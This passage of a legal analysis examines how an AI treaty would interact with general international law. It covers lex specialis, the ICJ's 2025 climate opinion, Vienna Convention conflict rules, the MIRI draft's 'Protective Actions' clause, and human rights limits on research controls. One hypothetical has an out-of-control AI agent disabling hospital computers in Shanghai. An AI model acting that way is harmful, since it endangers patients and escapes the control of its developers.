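Kiani, in *From ‘Nuclear Weapons’ to ‘Climate Change’*, traces the maxim through the ICJ's later cases. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court applied both human rights law and the law of armed conflict, and again called the latter *lex specialis*. In *Armed Activities* (2005), it found that Uganda had breached both bodies of law and did not mention the maxim. In Kiani's reading, the Court consistently prefers to integrate the rules. He quotes the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who considers *lex specialis* only a method of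 avoiding conflicts through interpretation.

Milanovic's description fits the Court's human rights cases, but states can set general rules aside by agreement, as they did with the local remedies rule in the space convention. That agreement was enough, and the lex specialis maxim was not needed to establish which rule was more specific. For an AI treaty, too, evidence of what the parties agreed should carry more weight than the treaty's subject matter alone.

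### Parallel treaties and the tuna dispute

The same problem arises when the older rule is in a treaty. In 1993 Australia, Japan and New Zealand concluded a convention on southern bluefin tuna, a valuable and badly depleted fish. Japan later began an experimental fishing programme outside the agreed quotas. Australia and New Zealand took Japan to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which contains general duties to conserve fish stocks and provides for compulsory settlement of disputes. Japan argued that the tuna convention, as the special law, had absorbed those general duties.

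In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2000), the tribunal rejected this part of Japan's case. It found that one act can breach several treaties, that states often conclude parallel treaties on one subject, and that a detailed agreement does not necessarily end the duties in the framework convention it implements.

Japan still won, because the tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction. The tuna convention required its parties to settle disputes by peaceful means of their own choice, and allowed litigation or arbitration only if every party to the dispute agreed. The tribunal held, by four votes to one, that this arrangement excluded the compulsory procedures of the law of the sea convention, although the tuna convention did not mention them. Japan remained bound by its general duties, but the applicants had no tribunal in which to enforce them.

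Sir Kenneth Keith dissented, arguing that states needed clearer words to opt out of compulsory procedures. Many treaties on fisheries and the environment have similar clauses about consultation and consent, so the majority's approach risked leaving much of the law of the sea convention's system without effect. In 2015 the tribunal in the *South China Sea* arbitration between the Philippines and China agreed with Keith and required a clear statement of exclusion. China rejects that arbitration as a whole, but the later tribunal has the better argument on this point. A clause in an AI treaty about settling disputes through consultation is weak evidence that governments meant to give up remedies they had under other treaties.

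### What the large emitters argued

The closest precedent for an AI treaty is in climate law, where states negotiated specialised treaties on a global risk to which older rules already applied. Two international courts have considered, in advisory opinions, whether those treaties displaced other international law. Such opinions answer a legal question from an authorised body and are not binding in themselves.

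Before the ICJ, a minority of participants argued that the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were the only relevant law. Kiani counts the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Germany and the Nordic countries among them, and quotes China's description of the treaties as *lex specialis* "tailor-made to address climate change".

They argued that the climate treaties balance competing interests through careful compromises, and that a court that adds customary duties may impose on a state the burden it negotiated to avoid. Saudi Arabia warned that this would undermine the consent and cooperation on which the treaties depend. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same argument. A government that accepts intrusive inspections in return for a fixed limit on training runs may not expect to face claims about runs below the limit.

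The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) addressed a version of the argument in May 2024, after a group of small island states asked what the law of the sea convention requires on climate change. The tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions can count as marine pollution, and that complying with the Paris Agreement would not by itself satisfy the duty to prevent such pollution. The two treaties contain separate obligations, and the tribunal did not consider the Paris Agreement *lex specialis* to the convention. Even if it were to some extent, the tribunal added, it should not be applied in a way that frustrates the convention's goal of protecting the sea.

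ITLOS was comparing one treaty with another, and it mainly handles disputes under the law of the sea convention. The ICJ has general jurisdiction, and McMenamin (2025) finds that it went much further than ITLOS in integrating the different areas of law.

### The ICJ's answer in 2025

In *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, its unanimous advisory opinion of July 2025, the ICJ first identified the law most directly relevant to climate change, including the climate treaties, human rights law, and the customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment. It then asked whether *lex specialis* excluded any of that law. In effect, this order meant that states seeking to exclude a rule had to justify its exclusion.

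The Court addressed that question in paragraphs 162 to 171. It began with harmonisation, then acknowledged that a specific rule sometimes takes precedence over a general one and sometimes elaborates it, in which case the general rule still guides interpretation. To tell these cases apart, the Court adopted the test from the commentary to Article 55. The Commission had written that commentary for rules on the consequences of a breach, but the Court applied the test to the duties themselves.

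The Court found no actual inconsistency between the climate treaties and other rules of international law. The preambles to the Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules and principles, from which the Court inferred that the parties saw a role for those rules in addressing climate change. It also found no discernible intention to displace them. The Court said that a treaty's object and purpose may show such an intention, but nothing in the purpose of these treaties suggested that they were meant to replace other law generally. Careful negotiation and a "calibrated set of interrelated rules" were not enough on their own. The parties knew what other law existed and could have expressed an intention to displace it.

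Later in the opinion, the Court gave the treaties some evidential weight. It said that a state that complies with them fully and in good faith probably also meets most of its customary duties on the climate, though compliance does not guarantee this.

### Criticism of the Court's reasoning

The Court's finding on inconsistency is brief, though much depended on it. Several large emitters argued that the Paris Agreement lets each party decide how much to cut its emissions. If they were right, a demanding customary duty would remove that freedom, which is a conflict under Pauwelyn's wide definition. The Court found no inconsistency before it had interpreted the Agreement's provisions on national contributions. It later read those provisions as leaving much less discretion than the emitters claimed, which removed most of the tension. The result is defensible, but a court would find it harder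 to reach if an AI treaty plainly stated that each party "may decide" what safety measures to adopt.

Kiani raises a different example, *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, in which a Canadian mining company brought a claim under a free trade agreement after Colombia restricted mining to protect the environment. The tribunal held that the agreement's environmental exception did not rule out compensation, which it called a default rule under international law. Kiani suggests that such investment protection may be inconsistent with a state's duty to adopt climate measures. Under the narrow definition of conflict, the two are consistent, because a state can regulate and pay compensation. But the cost may still deter it from regulating, and the Court's test does not obviously account for that pressure.

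Commentators also disagree about what the Court rejected. In a joint declaration, Judges Charlesworth, Brant, Cleveland and Aurescu wrote that it had unequivocally rejected the argument that the climate treaties are *lex specialis*. McMenamin describes the opinion similarly, as does Shrivastava's *Rejecting Lex Specialis, Affirming Systemic Integration* (2026). Kiani objects that the treaties can still be *lex specialis* in the interpretive sense, because they make general duties more precise. The text of the opinion supports him, since the Court concluded only that the climate treaties do not lead to a "general exclusion" of other rules. A particular provision might therefore still displace a particular rule.

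Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, makes a more political criticism, that the Court took a gamble by following the majority of states. Burri coded the participants' submissions and found that roughly 80 per cent favoured the wide approach and about 12 per cent opposed it, but the minority represents about half of the world's population. Burri thinks the large emitters might turn away from climate law or from international law more broadly. The same risk would exist for AI. The United States and China, the most likely parties to a major AI treaty, have both told the Court that a specialised treaty should take priority over the general law. They now know that the Court will not presume this, which makes it harder for either to claim later that an AI treaty excluded the general law by not mentioning it.

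### Five questions in order

No court has laid down the following sequence in full. It combines the ICJ's approach in 2025 with *ELSI* and the Commission's work.

1. Which general rule is at issue, and would it apply to the facts if there were no treaty? If it wouldn't, there is nothing to contract out of.
2. Are the parties free to set the rule aside? They cannot depart from a peremptory norm or take away the rights of states outside the treaty.
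3. Is a provision of the treaty inconsistent with the rule, even after an interpreter has tried to reconcile them? If so, the treaty provision normally prevails between the parties, as far as the inconsistency goes.
4. If there is no inconsistency, do the treaty's words, or perhaps its structure and purpose, show that the parties intended to exclude the rule? If they don't, both the treaty and the general rule apply.
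5. How far does any displacement extend? The general rule still governs everything outside those limits.

### The human-control clause under the test

Suppose the United States and China are bound by the human-control clause. An AI agent run by an American company breaks into hospital computers in Shanghai and disables them. The US government had known for weeks that the agent was out of control but did nothing. China invokes the customary duty of a state not to knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states. The United States replies that AI now has its own rule, which requires only "appropriate" measures.

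If the customary duty covers this kind of harm, it would apply without the treaty, and the two governments could set it aside between themselves. But the clause is not inconsistent with the duty, because the United States could have taken appropriate measures to keep the agent under control and also acted on what it knew. The word "appropriate" leaves room for judgement, but it does not give a state the right to ignore a known danger to another country.

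The clause also shows no intention to exclude other law. It has no exclusive wording, and no surrounding system of inspections or remedies implies that intention. The customary duty therefore applies alongside the clause, and a court might use it to decide what "appropriate" requires. The United States could still argue that a state which satisfies the clause has probably satisfied custom as well. The ICJ accepted a similar inference for the climate treaties, but a court would have much less basis for it here. The climate treaties contain reporting duties and, as the Court interpreted them, targets that must become more ambitious, while this clause is a single sentence about human control.

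### A clause that makes the treaty the only source of duties

Suppose the two governments add this sentence to an AI treaty: "This Agreement is the sole source of the Parties' international obligations concerning risks from advanced AI." The treaty also adopts the limits in the MIRI draft, and the training run that produced the agent in the hospital attack was too small to need approval under those limits.

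The treaty is still not inconsistent with custom, since it has no conflicting rule on such small runs, but this time the intention to exclude custom is explicit. The words "sole source" would probably satisfy even the *ELSI* chamber, at least for customary duties that specifically concern AI risk. China would then lose its claim under custom and have only its treaty rights, which might give it nothing.

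A court would have reasons to resist that outcome. General law normally still applies where the special law is silent, and the treaty has no rules for small models that cause harm. But parties can agree otherwise, so a narrower reading of the clause would be more persuasive. A judge could read "advanced AI" to mean only the models that the treaty regulates, so that customary law still governs the rest. "Risks" might likewise mean only dangers that have not yet materialised, which would exclude an attack on a hospital that the government knew about and ignored.

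The clause's effect is even less certain when a party breaches the treaty. If the United States carried out a prohibited training run, general international law would require it to stop and to repair any resulting damage. Those duties are "obligations" concerning AI risk, so the clause, read literally, would abolish them. Unless the treaty supplied remedies, breaching its prohibitions would then have no legal consequences. A court that followed *ELSI* would probably expect much more specific wording before reaching that result, and would read "obligations" as the duties about how to develop and control AI. The clause also could not sensibly exclude the general rule that treaties are binding, since its own force depends on that rule.

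Even between the two parties, the clause could not authorise aggression using AI, because the ban on aggression is peremptory. It would not affect Canada's claim if the agent had attacked a hospital in Toronto, or other states' right to hold a party to existing human rights treaties.

### How clear the words must be

The authorities disagree on how much evidence of intention a court needs. The *ELSI* chamber looked for words that made the intention clear. The *Korea – Procurement* panel would have accepted an expression that implied it, and under the commentary to Article 55 the intention need only be discernible. The ICJ's 2025 opinion can be read either way, since the Court allowed that an intention might appear from a treaty's object and purpose but also stressed that the parties could have expressed it if they had wanted to.

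One way to reconcile these statements is to require clearer treaty language when more is at stake. A court might infer from a treaty's structure that the parties had replaced an ordinary time limit or procedural rule, but it should be much more reluctant to infer that they had given up protection against serious harm from each other's territory. The *ELSI* chamber's reference to an "important" principle supports this approach, although no court has developed it into a general scale.

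It is also unsettled whether a treaty can contract out of general law by creating a detailed regime without saying that the regime is exclusive. In *Tehran Hostages* (1980), the ICJ called diplomatic law a self-contained regime. A host state that suspects diplomats of spying can expel them or break off relations, and the Court held that Iran could not hold them captive instead. No provision expressly made these remedies exclusive, but protection for diplomats would have little value if a host government could answer alleged abuses by detaining them. In *Nicaragua*, the Court remarked that a state should not normally bring a claim based on custom if a treaty provides a means of settling that claim. Both statements suggest that a specific mechanism can implicitly exclude a general remedy that would defeat the mechanism's purpose.

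The MIRI draft could produce a difficult case because it requires approval for mid-sized training runs. If an approved model later caused damage abroad, the state that hosted the run might argue that the approval process alone governs the risk. The ICJ's 2025 reasoning weighs against this argument, since under it a detailed and carefully balanced regime does not by itself displace custom. The state's position would improve if the treaty made approval final and gave those injured a special procedure for compensation, because a second claim under custom could then reopen a decision that the treaty parties had meant to settle. Even then, approval to train a model would not obviously cover everything that people later do with it.

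## Which rule prevails over earlier treaties, non-parties and peremptory norms

When interpretation cannot reconcile two treaties, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) determines which one a government should follow, based mainly on which states joined each treaty and which treaty came later. Peremptory norms and obligations under the UN Charter override these rules. An agreement that only limited its own members' AI projects would seldom involve either. The MIRI draft involves both, because its Article XII would let members attack data centres in other countries.

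### The later treaty and the earlier one

Under Article 30(3), if every party to the earlier treaty also joins the later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. Suppose ten states agree in 2027 to publish the location of every large data centre and to report AI accidents, and in 2029 the same ten agree to keep the locations secret. They must stop publishing the locations, but they still have to report accidents. Under Article 59, the whole earlier treaty ends if the parties meant the later one to govern the subject, or if the two are so incompatible that the parties could not apply both at once.

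These rules cover only treaties on "the same subject-matter", and lawyers disagree about how much that phrase includes. Borgen thinks two general human rights treaties would pass any reasonable test, but he would drop the requirement because many of the most important conflicts arise between treaties on seemingly different subjects, such as trade and the environment. If a court applied the requirement and decided that an AI treaty and a privacy treaty had different subjects, Article 30 would give neither priority, and the state would remain bound by both.

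Borgen also doubts that Article 30 describes what states do, although he finds no better single rule. His doubt matters for the United States, which has to follow these provisions only to the extent that they reflect custom.

### Three states and two treaties

Two treaties often have different parties. Suppose Arden, Boria and Corvia conclude a technology treaty in 2020 in which they promise not to restrict exports of computer chips to one another. In 2028 Arden and Boria, but not Corvia, conclude an AI treaty. It requires them to refuse chips to any data centre that inspectors cannot enter and to every country outside the treaty.

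Article 30(4) divides the problem into pairs of states.

| Pair | Treaty that governs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arden and Boria | The AI treaty, wherever the two conflict | Arden must refuse chips to an uninspected data centre in Boria, and Boria cannot complain under the 2020 treaty |
| Arden and Corvia | The 2020 treaty | Corvia can still insist that Arden allow chip exports |
| Boria and Corvia | The 2020 treaty | Corvia has the same right against Boria |

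Arden owes Boria a ban on exports to Corvia, but it also owes Corvia those exports. Article 30 does not determine which obligation Arden should break. Martti Koskenniemi, who drafted the 2006 conclusions on fragmentation for the International Law Commission, accepted that no general rule could settle this. Arden can choose, but it will be responsible to the state whose treaty it breaches. Corvia might also suspend the 2020 treaty if Arden's breach is serious enough.

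The Dutch Supreme Court had to make such a choice in *Short v. Netherlands* (1990). Charles Short, an American serviceman stationed in the Netherlands, had killed his wife. A NATO agreement required the Dutch to hand him over to the American authorities, who might have sought the death penalty. But the Netherlands had also accepted a European protocol abolishing the death penalty. The United States was a party only to the NATO agreement, so the protocol could not take away its rights. The court weighed the interests on each side and ruled against surrendering him. *Determining Hierarchy Between Conflicting Treaties* (2012) uses this case and others to argue that the Vienna rules do not resolve such conflicts adequately, and that courts in practice protect whichever interest they consider most important.

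Arden and Boria might describe their AI treaty as a side agreement that changes the 2020 treaty only as between the two of them. Article 41 allows this if the earlier treaty provides for it. If the earlier treaty is silent, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or duties or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The limits on chips that Arden and Boria sell to each other could meet these conditions, but the ban on sales to Corvia could not, because it takes away something they had promised Corvia.

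Side agreements are more useful when a few states want to do more than a wider treaty requires. For example, some parties to the Council of Europe convention could agree on strict limits for their own AI developers without reducing their obligations to the other parties.

The AI treaty also cannot bind Corvia without Corvia's consent (Article 34). Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create the duty and that the outside state expressly accept it in writing. If Arden and Boria wrote that "no state" may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, Corvia could lawfully ignore the limit unless it later became binding on Corvia as customary law.

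Scher and colleagues propose written acceptance of this kind for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose disputed status complicates membership. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could do the same for AI.

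### The poor fit with human rights treaties

Suppose all three states are also parties to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the AI treaty requires Arden and Boria to suppress research that the Covenant protects. If the treaties count as having the same subject, a mechanical reading of Article 30(4) gives the AI treaty priority between Arden and Boria. But researchers in both countries would bear the loss, not Boria, and neither government can waive the researchers' rights as it could waive its own claim to a shipment of chips.

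In the 1950s, the British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice distinguished treaties that exchange benefits among states from treaties that bind each state regardless of what the others do. Human rights treaties belong mainly to the second group. Arden must not torture its citizens even if Boria tortures its own, so it makes little sense to treat the Covenant as a set of separate deals between pairs of states. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention leads to a similar result, because an agreement between Arden and Boria to set aside free expression would undermine the Covenant's purpose, and Corvia has a legal interest in their compliance.

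Dates are also a weak guide to what states wanted. The Convention does not specify which date makes a treaty "later", and the usual view is that the adoption of the text counts. If China joined an AI treaty adopted in 2028 and then ratified the Covenant in 2030, the AI treaty would still be the later one, although accepting the Covenant was China's more recent decision. Most major human rights treaties are decades old, so almost every new security agreement would take priority over them if age were decisive. States could then avoid their obligations under the Covenant by making a new treaty, even though the UN Human Rights Committee considers that no party may withdraw from the Covenant.

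Koskenniemi's draft limits the rule that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one. It gives the later date most weight when the two treaties have linked institutions or similar aims, as a framework convention and its implementing agreement do. Between treaties in different fields, the date alone does not establish priority. The treaties should then be harmonised, but this must not undermine the rights of the parties or of third-party beneficiaries.

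The parties to the Covenant could still amend it together. But an amendment is an open decision about the rights themselves, and a later treaty on computer chips that happens to restrict publication is poor evidence that the parties made such a decision.

### The UN Charter and peremptory norms

Article 30 is subject to Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement, regardless of which came first. The other treaty remains valid, but states may not apply it where it conflicts with the Charter.

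Koskenniemi's draft extends this priority to binding decisions of the Security Council. The ICJ took the same approach in the *Lockerbie* cases in 1992. Libya claimed that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two of its nationals for bombing an American airliner over Scotland, rather than surrender them. The Security Council then required Libya to comply with the demands for their surrender, and the Court refused Libya interim protection because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. The Council could override an AI treaty in the same way, for instance by ordering sanctions against a country to which the treaty promised access to chips.

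A conflict with an existing peremptory norm is more serious because Article 53 makes the treaty void. The International Law Commission (2022) confirmed in its conclusions on these norms that the whole treaty is void, including provisions that would be lawful on their own.

Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerges later. If states one day recognised a peremptory ban on creating superintelligence, a treaty to build one jointly would become void from then on. Unrelated parts of that treaty could survive if the parties' consent had not depended on the void provisions and continuing to apply the remaining parts would not be unjust.

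### What Article XII of the MIRI draft allows

Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions". Any party may take them without prior approval if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working to develop or deploy superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to do so. The target need not be a party to the agreement. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

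Under the article, these actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the acting state may not use them to annex territory or change a government. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Except in emergencies, it should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

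The definition in Article II broadens the trigger for a Protective Action by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. A company that trained another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would therefore meet the first condition, even if it only wanted a better chatbot.

### Economic measures

The draft's economic measures are much easier to defend than its forcible ones. General international law does not usually require a state to sell goods to another country or admit its citizens. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that the American trade embargo did not violate the customary ban on intervention but did breach a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. Whether sanctions over AI are lawful will likewise depend largely on what the states involved have already promised each other.

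Many of them belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans. The rules have a security exception that covers, among others, measures taken in an "emergency in international relations". In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, but it left the government invoking the exception considerable room to judge what its security required. The United States rejects such review. A party to the AI agreement could try to justify export controls under the exception, but the agreement would not widen the exception in relation to WTO members outside it. Freezing a foreign central bank's assets would be harder to defend, because the bank may have immunity.

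Members could deal with some of these problems by agreeing to accept sanctions from one another for a breach. To sanction a non-party, they would need an exception in the earlier treaty or have to satisfy the separate rules on countermeasures.

### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. A missile strike on a foreign data centre is a use of force, and so is sending soldiers to seize its chips without the host government's consent. The law on cyber operations is less certain. Many governments would treat a cyber operation as force if it caused destruction comparable to a bombing, and some less damaging operations could still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

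The clause might cause legal trouble even if nobody used it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ reasoned that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. Scher and colleagues say they made Article XII explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement. A country outside the agreement could argue that this deterrent is an unlawful threat against it, although that argument is weaker for a general clause than for an ultimatum.

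Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter to justify force. That right arises only "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the Court reserved this term for the gravest uses of force and held that supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. Training a model involves no force. In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court added that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force merely to protect perceived security interests.

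Some states and lawyers accept self-defence shortly before an attack. They often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that such action required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Under that formula an attack must be imminent, whereas Article XII requires only that someone imminently intends to work on superintelligence. That person would still have to succeed, and the system would have to cause harm, before anything like an attack took place.

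Scher and colleagues fear a system that its makers cannot control, so most of the danger they describe would also be accidental. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ considered whether the alleged Iranian attacks had been aimed at the United States. If an armed attack requires this kind of intention, an accident would not be an armed attack by the state where the system was built, however many people it killed.

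### The argument from scale and speed

The case for Article XII begins with the possibility that a superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody could stop it once it existed. A rule that made states wait for the attack would then leave them with no useful right of self-defence. The British and American governments have argued that imminence depends partly on the gravity of an attack and on whether the victim will have another chance to prevent it. On that view, the last chance might come before a training run finishes. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments which understood the danger would probably act whether or not a treaty mentioned force, so it is better to set conditions in advance.

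This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not make the clause compatible with existing law. Even the broad view of imminence requires good reason to expect an attack. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. That may well be true, but the same estimate leaves a 90 per cent chance that no extinction would follow, and a state that bombs another country has to justify harm that is certain. The argument is weaker still for a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, since people have used models of that size since 2025 without a catastrophe.

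The claim about speed also depends on what a state discovers. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, according to figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026). A government that learned of a new site early would have time for diplomacy and an urgent meeting of the Security Council. It might have very little time if a laboratory that already had enough chips found a much more efficient algorithm.

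Scher and colleagues list several precedents for Protective Actions, mainly as evidence that such measures are feasible. The precedents give little support to the legal claim. No government openly justified Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as lawful self-defence. The United States and the United Kingdom relied mainly on Security Council resolutions to justify bombing Iraq in 1998, and Russia and China rejected that justification. Israel and the United States did invoke self-defence for their strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but many governments called the strikes unlawful.

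An earlier case, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, is closer to the argument in Article XII. Israel claimed that it had to act before Iraq could build nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter, and the United States voted for the resolution.

### Consent in advance by the parties

Consent is a better legal basis than self-defence for acting against a member. If a government invites foreign forces onto its territory, their presence is not a use of force against it. A state that joined the MIRI agreement would accept Article XII, including the promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action.

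States have occasionally given consent of this kind by treaty. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The Union's Assembly must decide to intervene, whereas Article XII lets a single state judge the evidence and act. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus allowed Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether those words covered military force.

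It is also unsettled whether advance consent remains effective if the government objects at the time of the strike. The ICJ held in *Armed Activities* that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without formality, though the consent in that case did not depend on a treaty with a notice period. If a treaty could make consent irrevocable, a powerful country might press a weaker one to give up the protection of Article 2(4) for years. The safer view is that an objection at the time overrides the earlier consent, at least for a military strike. Consent to inspectors or to a remote shutdown of chips would be easier to uphold.

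Members of the MIRI agreement would also not know exactly what they had accepted. In urgent cases, the head of its technical body could immediately lower the training limit for up to thirty days. The Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, without the approval of members outside the Council. A state could therefore be exposed to attack over a training run that would have been lawful when it joined, and a court would have good reason to doubt that the state had agreed to that.

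### Non-parties and states that have left

A country that never joined the treaty has not consented to it, so Article XII cannot make a strike on that country lawful. The country could regard the strike as an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies for help. Article XII(8) requires parties to refrain from reprisals and not to treat the action as aggression, but it does not bind non-parties.

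That promise could conflict with existing alliances. Suppose the United States and China joined the agreement, Norway did not, and China destroyed a Norwegian data centre. Norway could ask the United States for assistance under the North Atlantic Treaty, but Article XII would forbid American reprisals or sanctions against China. Under Article 30(4), the North Atlantic Treaty would govern relations between the United States and Norway. NATO members have also promised one another not to enter into international engagements that conflict with the North Atlantic Treaty, so the United States might breach that treaty just by joining the agreement.

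States that withdraw are in a similar position. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state, still a party, must give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. This duty is heavy, but a state can accept it by treaty. Under Article XV, former members remain subject to Protective Actions. A treaty can create obligations that outlast membership, but it is much harder to infer that a state that has openly left still consents to military attack.

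Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement of this kind, so that members can react if an outsider catches up. He thinks an outsider catching up is one of the events more likely to count as a fundamental change of circumstances, a limited ground for leaving a treaty under the Vienna Convention. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left for this reason and resumed advanced AI work could itself become a target.

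Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for measures against a state that has left a treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, and did not authorise military force. The case is a precedent for Council action, but it gives the remaining treaty parties no power to use force themselves.

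### Whether the clause could void the agreement

If Article XII authorises force that the Charter prohibits, Article 103 of the Charter prevents the parties from relying on that authorisation. Article 103 refers to conflicting "obligations", and most of Article XII is permissive, but this makes little difference because a permission in another treaty does not release a state from Article 2(4) of the Charter. The promise in Article XII not to impose sanctions is an obligation, so a binding Security Council decision requiring sanctions against the attacker would prevail over it.

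The more serious question is whether the clause conflicts with a peremptory norm. Koskenniemi's 2006 draft described the whole prohibition on the use of force as peremptory, but the only rule on force in the Commission's 2022 list of examples is the prohibition of aggression. Herbert, writing about Russia's war against Ukraine, leaves open whether the ban on lesser force is also peremptory, because that war is aggression in any case.

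The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombarding another state's territory, although the Security Council may find that an incident was not grave enough to qualify. A large unprovoked air strike would therefore probably count as aggression, but a limited cyber operation might not. The parties cannot change this by declaring that their Protective Actions are not aggression, because a peremptory norm would no longer restrain them if a few states could redefine it among themselves.

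If Article XII does authorise aggression, the entire agreement is void, including its limits on training and its system for tracking chips. A court would try hard to avoid that result. It could rely on the clause's reference to Article 51 to read the whole article as permitting only force that the Charter already allows. That reading would save the agreement, but Article XII would then add almost nothing to the law on self-defence. The reading is also strained, because the text expressly covers pre-emptive action against AI development.

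A court may never rule on whether the agreement conflicts with a peremptory norm. The Vienna Convention lets its parties take such disputes to the ICJ, but the United States is not a party and China has rejected that procedure. The two governments could disagree for years about whether their agreement was valid. They could reduce the risk by putting enforcement in a separate treaty, so that an unlawful provision there would not invalidate the limits on AI development. Scher and colleagues already expect different agreements to cover different parts of their proposal.

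### Action through the Security Council

The Security Council can authorise force even if no armed attack has occurred, provided it finds a threat to the peace. Its authority does not depend on a state's membership of an AI treaty, so it could act against non-parties and former members. It can also impose general duties, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution could prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the Council could decide separately whether a violation justified force.

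Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution, so one that the United States and China agreed on would still fail if Russia, France or the United Kingdom opposed it. The United States or China could also use its own veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement. Supporters of Article XII can fairly object that the Council might be useless in the case they fear most, a secret project run by a superpower, although a strike would also carry the greatest risk of nuclear war in that case.

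A more defensible clause would commit the parties to impose agreed economic measures, bring serious violations to the Security Council and support a request for authorisation. It could preserve self-defence "in accordance with Article 51" without claiming that AI development alone triggers that right. Such a clause would deter a determined government less than the present Article XII, but it would not put the whole agreement's validity in doubt.

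## Human rights limits on what an AI treaty can require

Articles VIII to X of the MIRI draft would affect AI researchers from the start, whereas its military clause would affect most people only if a government used it. The articles would require each member state to stop certain research on its own territory, punish people who continue it, and help inspectors keep track of people who could do it. Human rights law allows some of this if states can justify each restriction.

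### What the draft requires of researchers

Article VIII divides restricted research into two classes. Scientists may continue "controlled" research if their government monitors it and opens it to the treaty's technical body. They must stop "prohibited" research. The restricted subjects include methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training a model outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Member states also may not assist or share prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it.

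Under Article IX, each member needs an agency that tells researchers what the limits are and penalises those who cross them. Scher and colleagues expect that some penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The United States and China could verify compliance by having officials interview researchers and by placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

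Article X adds short-notice inspections. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site.

Most of the rights at stake are in two 1966 UN treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR).

| Measure in the MIRI draft | Right affected | Main legal difficulty |
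|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research | Expression (ICCPR, Article 19); scientific freedom (ICESCR, Article 15) | The boundary is vague and can move quickly |
| Penalties for prohibited research | Scientific freedom; protection from retroactive punishment (ICCPR, Article 15) | Researchers may not know in advance what is a crime |
| Interviews by American and Chinese officials | Privacy (ICCPR, Article 17); the right not to incriminate oneself (ICCPR, Article 14), if a prosecution follows | The draft does not specify whether a researcher may refuse |
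| Monitoring of employment | Privacy | It covers people who have never done restricted research |
| Embedded auditors | Privacy at work; scientific freedom | Auditors may see unrelated correspondence or influence the choice of projects |
| Inspection of people leaving a site | Privacy; liberty and movement (ICCPR, Articles 9 and 12) | Officials need no suspicion of the individual |

The number of people monitored would depend on how broadly the technical body defined its categories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Interviews and employment checks could also extend to anyone in an "adjacent" field, perhaps including a medical imaging specialist who has never trained a large model.

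Two foreign governments would receive the resulting information. Article IX calls for reports that keep personal details as confidential as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR, considers that people should be able to find out which authorities hold files on them and to have errors corrected. Articles VIII to X provide no procedure for either.

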